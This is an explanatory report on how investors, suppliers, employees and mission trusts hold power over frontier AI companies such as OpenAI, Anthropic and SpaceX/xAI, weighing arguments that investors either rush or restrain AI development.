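# Investor and shareholder control over frontier AI companies

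## How investors gain power over an AI company

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI lab xAI. Their work requires vast computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic have turned to outside investors to pay for it. OpenAI had completed a $122 billion funding round by April 2026 and was still on course to spend about $25 billion more than it would earn that year, Outlook Business reported. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in November 2026 from its stock market listing and an accompanying private share sale, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

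People who invest on this scale normally expect a say in the company's decisions, but at most frontier AI companies, founders, a trust or a foundation hold the deciding votes. Who has a say matters because the developers themselves describe the technology as dangerous. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has warned its AI could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people. Some observers hope investors will restrain reckless founders. Others think investors mostly press for faster sales, and a third group trusts neither investors nor founders as a check.

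### Shares and boards

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Its holder usually has a claim on the company's value, a vote on certain decisions and a right to sue if the directors break their duties.

Young companies seldom pay dividends, so in practice an investor's claim on value is worth what the next buyer will pay for it. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, has invested about $1 billion in Anthropic since 2023. By November 2026, press reports valued its stake at about $14 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. An investor's share of a company's value, called its economic stake, need not match its share of the votes.

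Many large investors think that a shareholder's votes should match the value of their stake. The Council of Institutional Investors, an American association whose members include public pension funds, reminded SpaceX in a June 2026 letter that it treats "one share, one vote" as a bedrock principle (CII, 2026). SpaceX has dual-class shares instead. Members of the public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten votes each, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic's founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters but no claim on profits or assets, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

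Companies can also limit shareholders' right to sue. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX requires its shareholders to take their claims to binding arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case.

In an ordinary business, shareholders exercise control indirectly by electing a board of directors, which sets strategic priorities and appoints and replaces the senior executives (jeanne-s, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic work differently. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI's for-profit company, appoints and removes that company's directors, according to Gill Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, which are for-profit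 companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the business alongside shareholders' returns.

Choosing a company's directors gives only indirect control over who manages it. The Trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It can only replace directors, who could then dismiss him, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which cites the company's prospectus. SpaceX's directors do not have that power over Musk. Fortune reported that only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, and he controls that vote.

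### The means of influence

Voting is the cheapest way for investors to gain power, since casting a ballot costs almost nothing. Anyone with voting shares can do it, before or after a company lists. Shareholders vote on directors, mergers, changes to the company's charter, and shareholder proposals, which are resolutions that a shareholder puts to the annual meeting and that usually do not bind the board. How much a vote matters depends on who holds the rest. Musk had 85.1 percent of SpaceX's votes before the listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). At Anthropic, all the Class A shares, the kind on sale to the public, together carry 49.9 percent of the votes. An investor who disagrees with the founders of either company can vote against them but cannot outvote them, however many shares it buys on the exchange.

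A board seat gives an investor much more power, because directors speak and vote at the meetings where executives present their plans, and help decide who the executives are. Investors usually get seats while a company is private and needs a particular backer to lead a funding round. Some settle for an observer, who attends meetings and reads the papers but has no vote. But a director owes a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care, to the company and its shareholders as a body, and so cannot simply carry out the wishes of the fund that nominated them. Anyone who knows a listed company's secrets is also barred from trading on them. Competition law restricts rivals from sharing directors, which makes it harder for investors that compete with the company to take a seat. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic by the time of the listing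 and has neither a director nor an observer there.

Investors in private companies can also write vetoes into the contract. Venture funds typically buy preferred shares, which rank ahead of ordinary shares if the company is sold or fails. The terms list acts that need the holders' consent, such as selling the business, issuing shares that rank higher still, or rewriting the charter. An investor has to negotiate these rights before investing, while it can still walk away, and may have to pay a higher price per share in return. The rights usually lapse when the company goes public and preferred shares convert into ordinary ones. A veto lets investors block a transaction but not make managers do anything, and the acts it covers usually concern the investors' money. The parties could add the release of an untested model to the list, but such a clause would be unusual.

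An investor who provides money in stages has repeated chances to bargain. Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in installments of $5 billion, and NDTV Profit reports that each depends on Anthropic reaching a set level of computing capacity. These terms reward expansion, but an investor worried about accidents could tie the money to safety tests instead. Investors can also demand changes to a company's structure. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit. According to jeanne-s, SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, offered $30 billion if OpenAI removed the cap and only $20 billion otherwise, and OpenAI removed it. Withholding money works best on a private company that will soon need more, but if the company runs short, the investor's earlier stake loses value.

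Suppliers of computing capacity can keep their power over an AI company after it goes public. AI companies need specialized chips to train and run their models, and few suppliers can provide enough of them. OpenAI told prospective investors in March 2026 that Microsoft accounted for "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to documents reported by CNBC and cited by Outlook Business. Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion for cloud services through April 2036, whether or not it uses them, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. Cloud companies also bring in customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit. A supplier can have this kind of power without owning shares. Anthropic pays SpaceX, a direct rival, $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity,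 Axios reported.

AI companies and their computing suppliers depend on each other. Amazon has built a campus of data centers for Anthropic's models, and if it abruptly cut Anthropic off, it would have idle buildings, lose revenue and probably face a lawsuit. In practice, a supplier can make more use of its position by deciding whom to serve first, or on what terms to renew a contract, than by threatening to cut off service.

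Selling shares is the clearest way for an investor to show displeasure. Enough selling lowers the price, which hurts a company that pays its staff partly in shares or hopes to issue more. In a private company, the seller must first find a buyer and often needs the company's permission. Once the company is listed, anyone can sell at once, except early holders who have agreed not to sell for a period called a lock-up. Even the prospect of sales can lower the price, as happened at SpaceX. The company sold about 639 million of its 13.2 billion shares in its June offering, and a further 4.2 billion were due to come out of lock-up by the end of the year. Root's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX holdings revealed* reports that the price fell from about $171 at the end of June to below about $120 for much of July because investors feared that early backers would sell. They were worried about the supply of shares,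 not the company's conduct. Selling in protest lowers the price in the same way, but the seller gives up the vote and any later gain, and the shares may pass to someone who cares less about the matter.

Anyone can put public pressure on a company at any stage, including people who own no shares. Before SpaceX listed, public pension funds lobbied for a time limit on its dual-class shares, and Fortune described a letter in which fund overseers protested that Musk could lose his posts only by voting against himself. Such letters take staff time and perhaps use up some goodwill, and a founder-controlled company can ignore them for a long time. Meta resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab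 via ‘Founder LLC’*. The activists can't be credited with the settlement on this evidence, but they did warn of a risk that ended up costing all of Meta's shareholders money, including those with no power to make the founder listen.

### Four kinds of investor

Venture funds gather money from pension funds, endowments and wealthy families and invest it in private companies. They must return the money, typically after about ten years, so they need a sale or stock market listing for every investment within that time. Most of their investments disappoint, so a few enormous successes must make up for the rest. Spark Capital, for example, put $777 million into Anthropic between May 2023 and May 2026, and Asianet Newsable cites a value of $7 billion for its stake. Venture funds have the most power early, when they hold board seats and vetoes. They have good reason to prefer fast growth, because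 once the lock-up that follows a listing ends, they can sell their shares before any harm from the company's later conduct affects them, although they bear the loss if a disaster happens sooner.

Strategic partners invest in a company they also do business with. Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, according to Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic*. Such a partner can profit from sales even if its stake in the company does badly. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, as Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported. Seven companies bought $26 billion of shares alongside Anthropic's listing: AMD, Broadcom, Google,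 Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. They all sell chips, memory or cloud services, or make the chips that others sell, so they gain when AI companies build more.

Investors that also supply an AI company leave slowly. Amazon has to keep its Anthropic shares for six months to a year after the listing, and its supply contract runs for almost a decade. Its shares carry no ordinary votes and generally convert to voting shares only when an unrelated buyer acquires them, so Amazon can sell voting power that it cannot use itself.

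Employees receive shares, or options to buy them, as part of their pay. At OpenAI they held about 25 percent of the company in March 2026, by jeanne-s's count. Their strongest influence comes from being able to resign, since experienced researchers are scarce and rivals want them. OpenAI's directors saw this in November 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reversed the decision within days under pressure from staff and investors. Employees can quit quickly, but while the company is private they can sell their shares only when it permits a sale. Many joined out of interest in the work or concern about its dangers, and may want things that an investment fund would not. But their savings depend on the company's valuation, which gives them a reason to dislike delay. A stock market listing reduces that dependence somewhat, because people who have sold some shares can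 better afford to object or leave.

When an AI company lists on a stock exchange, it gains public shareholders, including individuals, pension funds, and professional managers who pick stocks and can sell within seconds. Index funds, by contrast, hold whatever companies are on a published list, in proportion to their size, and cannot sell one because they dislike how it is run. Intropic, a research firm, estimated that index funds would buy up to 30 percent of the shares in Anthropic's offering by the end of 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Nasdaq, where SpaceX and Anthropic listed, has also cut the wait before a very large newcomer can enter its main index from three months to 15 trading days. Whitehead argues that this weakens managers who pick stocks and want to bargain over governance, because index funds will buy the shares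 regardless.

An index fund that cannot sell its shares can influence a company only by voting and expressing its views, and its votes cannot change the outcome where founders control it. A large index fund also has an unusual reason to discourage harm to others. It is a "universal owner", meaning that it holds a slice of nearly the whole market, so damage that an AI company does to banks, hospitals or power grids lowers the value of the fund's other holdings.

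### Who elects the board, and who has invested

Stakes change with every large sale of shares. Microsoft's 27 percent and SoftBank's 11 percent of OpenAI date from before the close of its $122 billion funding round, in which Amazon promised $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank promised $30 billion each. At the round's valuation of $852 billion, Amazon's $50 billion would buy just under 6 percent. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI will not list before 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* took its percentages from a filing made two days before Anthropic's listing. Anthropic then sold more shares than it had planned, so the true figures are probably a little lower. Alphabet, which owns Google, is the largest outside holder revealed in SpaceX's shareholder disclosures, with 551 million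 shares, or about 4 percent. Valor Management, an investment firm, came next with 3.8 percent in June, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk holds only 46.4% of SpaceX*.

| Company | Listed or private | Who elects the board | Largest outside investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private (November 2026) | OpenAI Foundation (May 2026) | Microsoft 27%, SoftBank 11% (March 2026); Amazon has since promised $50 billion |
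| Anthropic | Listed since November 19, 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; the founders' special share decides the other seats (November 2026) | Amazon 14.7%, Google 13.7%, both without ordinary votes (November 2026) |
| Alphabet (Google) | Listed since 2004 | Shareholders, with a majority of votes in the founders' hands (May 2026) | Fund managers, chiefly Vanguard and BlackRock (2025) |
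| Meta | Listed since 2012 | Shareholders, with a majority of votes in Mark Zuckerberg's hands (May 2026) | Fund managers, chiefly Vanguard and BlackRock (2025) |
| SpaceX/xAI | Listed since June 12, 2026 | Musk, through Class B shares (June 2026) | Alphabet about 4% (August 2026), Valor 3.8% (June 2026) |
| Microsoft | Listed since 1986 | All shareholders, one vote per share (2025) | Fund managers, chiefly Vanguard and BlackRock (2025) |

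## The case that investors push AI companies to move too fast

People who think investors make AI companies less safe usually begin with share prices. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and investors valued it at over $2 trillion on its first day of trading, about 29 times its annualized revenue. Anyone who pays that much needs the company to keep growing very fast. A Los Angeles Times columnist wrote in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that the valuation rests on an expectation that growth "will continue into the limitless future".

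Even rapid growth can disappoint such buyers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's revenue growth at 45 percent over those three months and called it "not good growth". According to him, prediction markets lowered their valuation of the company by about 4 percent on the news.

Managers can try to meet these expectations by releasing models early. Holding a model back for more tests delays revenue, and the accounts don't show the accidents that testing prevents. Legal experts interviewed for NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) thought the demands on a public company might distort safety decisions that could hurt its share price, such as delaying a risky model. Delay is especially expensive for a company with large fixed costs. The Los Angeles Times counted roughly $500 billion of computing contracts that Anthropic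 cannot cancel, although many of its customers can stop buying at any time.

People who hold this view conclude that control should belong to those bound to a mission, who can refuse a release when refusing costs money. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". These predictions are based on incentives and were made in the weeks around Anthropic's listing, before the company had reported any quarterly results as a public company.

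### Amoral drift

Economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales offer a more general theory of how a company loses its social purpose. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), they reject Milton Friedman's argument that companies should pursue only profit. They argue that governments cannot regulate away every harm, and that a company can often avoid a harm more cheaply than anyone can repair it later. For example, not burning coal is more efficient than cleaning the air afterwards. Shareholders with a conscience may therefore want their company to give up some profit. Yet the company can turn harmful even when most of its shareholders would prefer otherwise, a process they call amoral drift.

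In 2025, the Harvard Law Review summarized their reasoning in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. The reasoning starts with a company that can operate cleanly or, for more profit, in a "dirty" way that harms other people. Its shareholders would like it to stay clean, but they care about the harm only to the extent that they feel responsible for it. A bidder who plans to make the company dirty offers to buy their shares at a higher price. Each shareholder weighs the extra money against the harm, taking into account how likely his or her own decision is to settle the outcome.

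A hypothetical example shows why most shareholders sell. Suppose a share is worth $100, the bidder offers $105, and each shareholder would give up $20 to keep the company clean. A sole owner would refuse the offer. But a small shareholder who expects the bid to succeed, and who has only a 1% chance of changing the result, weighs a $5 gain against an expected loss of 20 cents, and sells. The others do the same, so the bid succeeds, and each shareholder gains $5 but suffers a harm they would have paid $20 to prevent.

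Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate such a bid and adopt the dirty strategy themselves, which raises the share price and leaves a bidder less to gain. Many directors also believe the law requires them to maximize shareholder value, so they may adopt it even when they expect no bid.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. He said Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the Twitter directors' advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum.

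According to Altiorem's summary of *Companies should maximize shareholder welfare not market value*, clean companies can become dirty, but the reverse is rare. A buyer who wants to clean up a dirty company has to pay for profits that it will then give up. A harmful takeover bid fails if enough shareholders refuse on principle to sell, even when each one's shares have little effect on the outcome.

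A founder who wants to prevent drift can write the clean policy into the company's charter, issue dual-class shares or install a board like a charitable foundation's. These measures all take power from ordinary shareholders, but Hart and Zingales also propose giving shareholders more power by letting them vote on company policy. Unlike selling shares, casting a ballot doesn't earn a shareholder a premium. With the same numbers, the $5 gain and the $20 loss both depend on the one chance in a hundred that the ballot is decisive, so the shareholder votes to stay clean. On this theory, shareholders' wishes are less of a danger than their freedom to sell to someone with different wishes. Hart and Zingales later observed in *The New Corporate Governance* (2022) that some shareholders were pressing companies to take actions that might lower their market value.

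The basic model depends on hostile takeovers, which are barely possible at most frontier AI companies because of who holds their votes. Directors' beliefs about their duties and the wish for a high share price could still cause drift. The Los Angeles Times points to Google, which listed in 2004 with the motto "Don't be evil" and by 2011 faced a federal charge that it had deceptively breached consumers' privacy. But Google's founders kept control of the votes throughout those years, so if the company did drift, it was because of other pressures or the founders' own choices, not because outside shareholders forced it to.

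### Employees and suppliers with shares

OpenAI and Anthropic adopted structures that weaken shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* asks whether the two companies were "solving for the wrong variable". It argues that the most dangerous pressure comes from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own a share of a company's future profits and could cripple the company by leaving.

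An employee who receives only a salary, or a supplier who is owed only a fixed sum, has reason to prefer a stable company, because they could lose the job or the payment if a gamble fails. If they also own shares, they gain when a gamble succeeds. Startups pay in shares because they have little cash and banks seldom lend to them. OpenAI's shares rose quickly in value. Employees sold some in February 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, compared with $29 billion the year before. Venture funds are similarly willing to take risks, but unlike employees and suppliers, they cannot withdraw the researchers or the computing power.

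The chapter uses this idea to explain why OpenAI's board had to take Altman back in 2023, after employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs. It describes its account of the board's reasoning as speculation. Employees may also have backed Altman out of loyalty, or because they thought the board had acted badly, and their conduct alone does not show whether they acted for these reasons or for money.

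The chapter called the threat from traditional shareholders "virtually nonexistent", a claim that is harder to defend now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. But the listing has also made the superstakeholders much richer. NPR reported that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model, neutralizing the trustees' power.

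Companies could try to pay employees for caution. One proposal is to grant them more shares after three years if the company meets safety goals, and fewer if accidents occur. But safety is hard to measure, and a board that no longer prioritizes it could set easy goals. Some dangers may also take decades to appear, and few employees would wait that long for their pay. Another proposal is to pay staff and suppliers with cash raised from bonds that the company need not repay if it keeps its social promises. Buyers of these bonds would have to be willing to lose money for a good cause, and AI companies need far more capital than such buyers are likely to supply. The chapter ends by arguing that citizens who take AI's dangers seriously should not leave the problem to private companies.

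### Aligned structuring

Legal scholar Gad Weiss examines the same experiments more systematically in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. He uses "aligned structuring" to mean dividing a startup's control and profits so that the public interest comes before profit in decisions about developing and releasing AI. To pass his two tests, it must improve those decisions and must not cause more damage, by driving away money and talent, than it prevents.

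Founders and investors normally share control of a startup. OpenAI and Anthropic instead gave much of it to outsiders with no financial interest, whom Weiss calls "alignment stewards". These stewards are supposed to settle the conflict of interest that arises because the people who profit from a release do not bear all the harm it may cause. Weiss doubts that formal votes are enough, because investors, suppliers and founders can still withhold the money, computing power or knowledge that the company needs. Even a steward who cares only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail.

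Some unsafe decisions come from greed, but even a steward who resists pressure can fail to notice the danger, which Weiss calls a competence problem. Removing directors' financial interests does not teach them more about the technology. Founders usually know more about the product than outside directors, and may be better at spotting what could go wrong with it.

Weiss is also skeptical of profit caps, such as the one OpenAI once placed on its investors' returns. A large technology company may invest mainly to gain early access to new models or find customers for its other products, and it can profit through commercial contracts that the cap does not cover, so a cap may not make it care less about money as intended. Capped owners may also become less willing to give up value today for gains later, which stricter safety standards require.

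This last point is in tension with the Harvard chapter's claim that a large potential gain makes owners reckless. Both effects are plausible, because an owner with unlimited upside has more reason to gamble on a risky release but also more to lose if an accident destroys the company. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the danger threatens the company itself or mainly other people.

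Startups may also choose an unusual legal form, such as a public benefit corporation, to protect directors from being sued by profit-seeking shareholders for favoring safety. Weiss thinks the fear of such lawsuits is largely overstated, since directors of ordinary companies already have wide discretion. He also argues that the drawbacks of these structures are too great for most AI startups because they deter investors and skilled staff. Anthropic's structure has not stopped it from raising enormous sums, though investors might be less accommodating to a less sought-after startup. Weiss advises policymakers to look past a company's formal structure and find out who actually holds power.

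### The companies' own reasons

OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit partly so they could control AI development without a duty to maximize profit, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. After OpenAI began to sell stakes, it advised investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation". In its charter, OpenAI promises to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders "that could compromise broad benefit".

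Anthropic argues in its prospectus, the document it had to file before selling shares to the public, that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", The Straits Times reported. It also warns that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and reduce the value of the shares on sale. Ortutay quotes the company as saying that it has tried to minimize the Long-Term Benefit Trust trustees' exposure to its financial performance, so that they are independent enough to judge whether it is balancing profit and mission properly.

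Anthropic asks the public to trust its trustees because they have no financial stake in the company, but also to trust its founders, who each have a stake worth more than $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give 80 percent of their shares to charity, which weakens their motive to get richer. But a higher share price would still give them more money for the causes they hope to fund.

Anthropic cites its decisions to hold back products as evidence of restraint. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity skills, and chose not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computing capacity for research and safety. Restricting Mythos Preview probably cost the company sales. The decision on image and video generators is weaker evidence, because a company short of computing capacity might also forgo them for commercial reasons. Mowshowitz reads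 the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and notes that the company will slow its most advanced work only if the rest of the industry does the same.

### Patient investors

Many investors are willing to wait for their money, which is the main objection to the view that they push for speed. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience as it burned billions of dollars. Anyone who buys shares for profits in the 2030s has good reason to fear a disaster that would wipe out those profits.

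A rough calculation shows how much delay such an investor might accept. If shareholders in a $2 trillion company want a return of 10 percent a year, a delay that pushes back all future profits by three months and has no other effect costs them about $47 billion, or 2.4 percent of the company's value. They should accept the delay if the extra tests reduce the risk of a company-destroying disaster by more than 2.4 percentage points. Anthropic's experience gives the objection some support, since investors paid a record sum for its shares after it restricted Mythos Preview.

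But investors who accept losses may not accept delays. They tolerate spending on computing capacity because they expect it to produce faster growth. A late release can also lose customers permanently. If the same three months cost the company a tenth of its future profits as well, shareholders should refuse the delay unless it lowers the chance of disaster by about 12 percentage points. Anthropic appears to see its position as precarious. Mowshowitz reports its claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its research.

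Even without competition, investors count only part of the damage from a serious accident, because they can lose no more than they paid for their shares, while other people could lose far more. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, calls for a second prospectus to cover the risks to everyone else, complaining that the company says little about them. Suppose the disaster in the example would also cost outsiders $20 trillion. The three-month delay would then be worthwhile for society if it lowered the chance of disaster by just 0.2 percentage points, ignoring what the public loses by waiting for a useful product. Shareholders who looked only at this one company would still need a reduction of 2.4 points to favor the delay.

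## The case that investors restrain AI companies

People who want investors to have more power over AI companies point out that shareholders would lose their money if a disaster destroyed the company. They also argue that shareholders can demand information about a company's dangers and, in an ordinary company, can remove leaders who make mistakes. They conclude that shareholders should have more votes than founders usually allow them.

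The case combines two arguments that need different evidence. The first is that investors have a financial reason to want safety, but that fails if they expect to profit from rushing. The second is that somebody must be able to dismiss a company's leaders, since even well-meaning ones make mistakes, and that shareholders are the usual choice. This could hold even if investors had no special interest in safety, but someone who accepts it might still prefer to give that power to a regulator or a court.

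### Money at stake

Founders also lose money in a disaster, but they may care about other things more than money. Musk once told Tesla's shareholders that he did not feel comfortable "building a robot army" if they could then oust him (Adams and Ferreira, 2026, *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*). Outside shareholders gain nothing from a founder's ambition unless it is profitable, so they have reason to object when a founder, out of rivalry or conviction, takes a dangerous gamble that the likely profit does not justify.

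Open MIC, a nonprofit that works mainly through shareholder campaigns, cites social media as a precedent in *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026). It argues that social media companies shielded their founders from investors, and that the founders' unchecked decisions contributed to harm and persistent financial underperformance. Meta's settlement over children's safety is consistent with the claim about harm. The claim about underperformance is harder to accept, since Meta and Alphabet are among the most valuable companies in the world.

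Investors can also force companies to disclose dangers, as Anthropic had to do in its prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a prospectus contains a serious falsehood or omission, so a company that hid a dangerous incident could owe them a great deal of money. After a listing, shareholders can ask for more disclosure. For example, a proposal about false information from Google's AI won 28.9 percent of the independent vote, by Open MIC's count.

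But a company can weaken these rights. Three days before SpaceX listed, the Council of Institutional Investors warned in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) that its members might soon lose the protection of Section 11. To use it, buyers have to trace their shares to the filing, which becomes practically impossible once early holders sell older shares on the same market. They usually wait 180 days, but SpaceX planned to let many sell within two or three months. Its draft bylaws also restricted shareholder proposals to holders of at least 3 percent of the voting shares, a stake worth about $53 billion at the listing valuation of $1.77 trillion.

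### Leaders whom investors cannot dismiss

The most detailed warning about leaders who answer to nobody is *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026). They study "self-appointed mission guardians", their term for people who can override a company's investors, decide how much profit it should give up for a social mission, and choose their own successors.

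Companies appoint independent guardians to represent society because they believe directors chosen by investors cannot be trusted to serve it. Fried and Reiter call these guardians "agents without principals", because nobody they represent can replace them. A company can reward managers for higher profits, but it has no comparable way to reward guardians for benefiting humanity.

Weiss and other critics expect guardians to give in to commercial pressure and do too little. Fried and Reiter accept that this could happen but think guardians may also do too much. Their worst case is "double trouble", in which guardians both harm investors and bring about the opposite of what their mission requires.

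They count only three companies that have combined outside investors with guardians whose mission was sharply at odds with profit from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia don't qualify because they have no outside investors whose money the guardians could sacrifice. Hershey and Novo Nordisk do have such investors, but the bodies that control them need profits. The Hershey Trust holds about 80 percent of the chocolate maker's votes and uses its income to support a school, so its trustees would breach their duty if they appointed directors who put other goals ahead of profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation depends on the drug company's dividends to fund medical research.

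This definition makes sense for studying conflicts between profit and mission, but three companies are too few to show how often guardians fail. A broader definition would include Hershey and Novo Nordisk, which have long been controlled by people investors did not choose.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To secure the deal, it agreed to give independent directors nine of the subsidiary's 11 board seats. Only these directors could elect their successors or remove one another. Unilever filled the other two seats, appointed the chief executive, and controlled finances and operations. The board was primarily responsible for Ben & Jerry's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and it could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with that brand.

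For two decades, the board and Unilever kept their disputes private. The board claims that in 2008 it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, by arguing that closing it would devastate the local economy. If so, the arrangement worked much as its designers intended.

The open conflict began in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold its ice cream in Israel for more than 30 years. The directors wanted to end sales in the territories Israel controlled beyond its 1967 borders. Israeli law forbids sellers to discriminate by location, so the company could stop selling there only by leaving Israel altogether.

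Supporters of Israel boycotted both companies, at least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. Unilever settled with him in June 2022 by transferring the Israeli business to him, including the right to sell in the territories indefinitely. The directors, whose attempt to end these sales had helped make them permanent, sued Unilever that July and again in 2024.

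In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit on the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, removing the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026, the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

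Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the 2021 announcement. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure measures the cost of the dispute alone, because Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time. Fried has disclosed that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in his paper with Reiter.

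The directors' failure to achieve their own goal is better established than the cost to investors, but its lesson is less clear. Unilever defeated them because it controlled the business and could hand it to Zinger. Someone who shared their aims might conclude that the directors had too little power. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misjudged the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

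### What follows for OpenAI and Anthropic

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI directors' attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023. When an executive protested that the board could not have a duty to let the company die, one director answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". After about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave, the board relented, and all but one of its members stepped down. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two senior researchers with a reputation for caution, later left to found competing companies.

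Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors endangered investors' money and may have made OpenAI less safe. They doubt that directors answerable to people with money at risk would have done the same. But they concede that the board may have had reasons other than safety, and nobody knows how long the cautious researchers would have stayed under Altman if the board had done nothing.

Fried and Reiter think the danger remains despite OpenAI's 2025 reorganization. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that the Foundation keep control. OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters, and a Foundation committee can halt a model's release.

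Fried and Reiter do not expect another crisis soon. Whoever selected the present directors presumably wanted people who would behave differently from their predecessors, and if the board stopped a project, engineers could take it to a rival. But new directors will eventually take over, in circumstances nobody can predict. Ben & Jerry's guardians went about 20 years before their first open conflict.

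They preferred Anthropic's May 2026 structure, under which a large enough majority of shareholders could alter the Long-Term Benefit Trust and so, presumably, remove the trustees. They thought this "kill switch" would discourage trustees from acting unreasonably. They also admitted that the switch would make it harder for trustees to protect the public, and that they did not know why Anthropic had avoided a crisis.

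Fried and Reiter are mainly concerned with harm to investors and the quality of guardians' decisions, not catastrophic risk from AI. They acknowledge that AI could threaten humanity and say they do not know whether OpenAI's structure is good for society. Someone who fears a catastrophe could therefore accept their account of both failures and still want guardians, because a chance of preventing one is worth losing a few billion dollars. Fried and Reiter reply that guardians at one or two companies would achieve little, because competitors would rush to take up whatever those companies abandoned.

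### Equal votes and time limits

Fried and Reiter criticize guardians who have no money at stake. The campaign for equal votes instead targets founders who own a large share of a company and control an even larger share of its votes.

The Council of Institutional Investors adopted "one share, one vote" as its first policy in 1985. It argues that the rule keeps a board answerable to everyone who supplies the company's money, and that unequal votes entrench managers and reduce a company's value over time. It objected to SpaceX's ten-vote shares and to a rule that lets Class B holders elect 51 percent of the directors as long as a single Class B share exists.

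Giving every share one vote would change less at SpaceX than this suggests. Adams and Ferreira put Musk's economic stake at about 42 percent. If every shareholder voted, his opponents would need the support of about 86 percent of the other shares to defeat him. He would lose his guaranteed majority but would still win most contests. At OpenAI and Anthropic, equal votes per share would not give investors control of the board, because the Foundation and the Trust have separate rights to choose directors.

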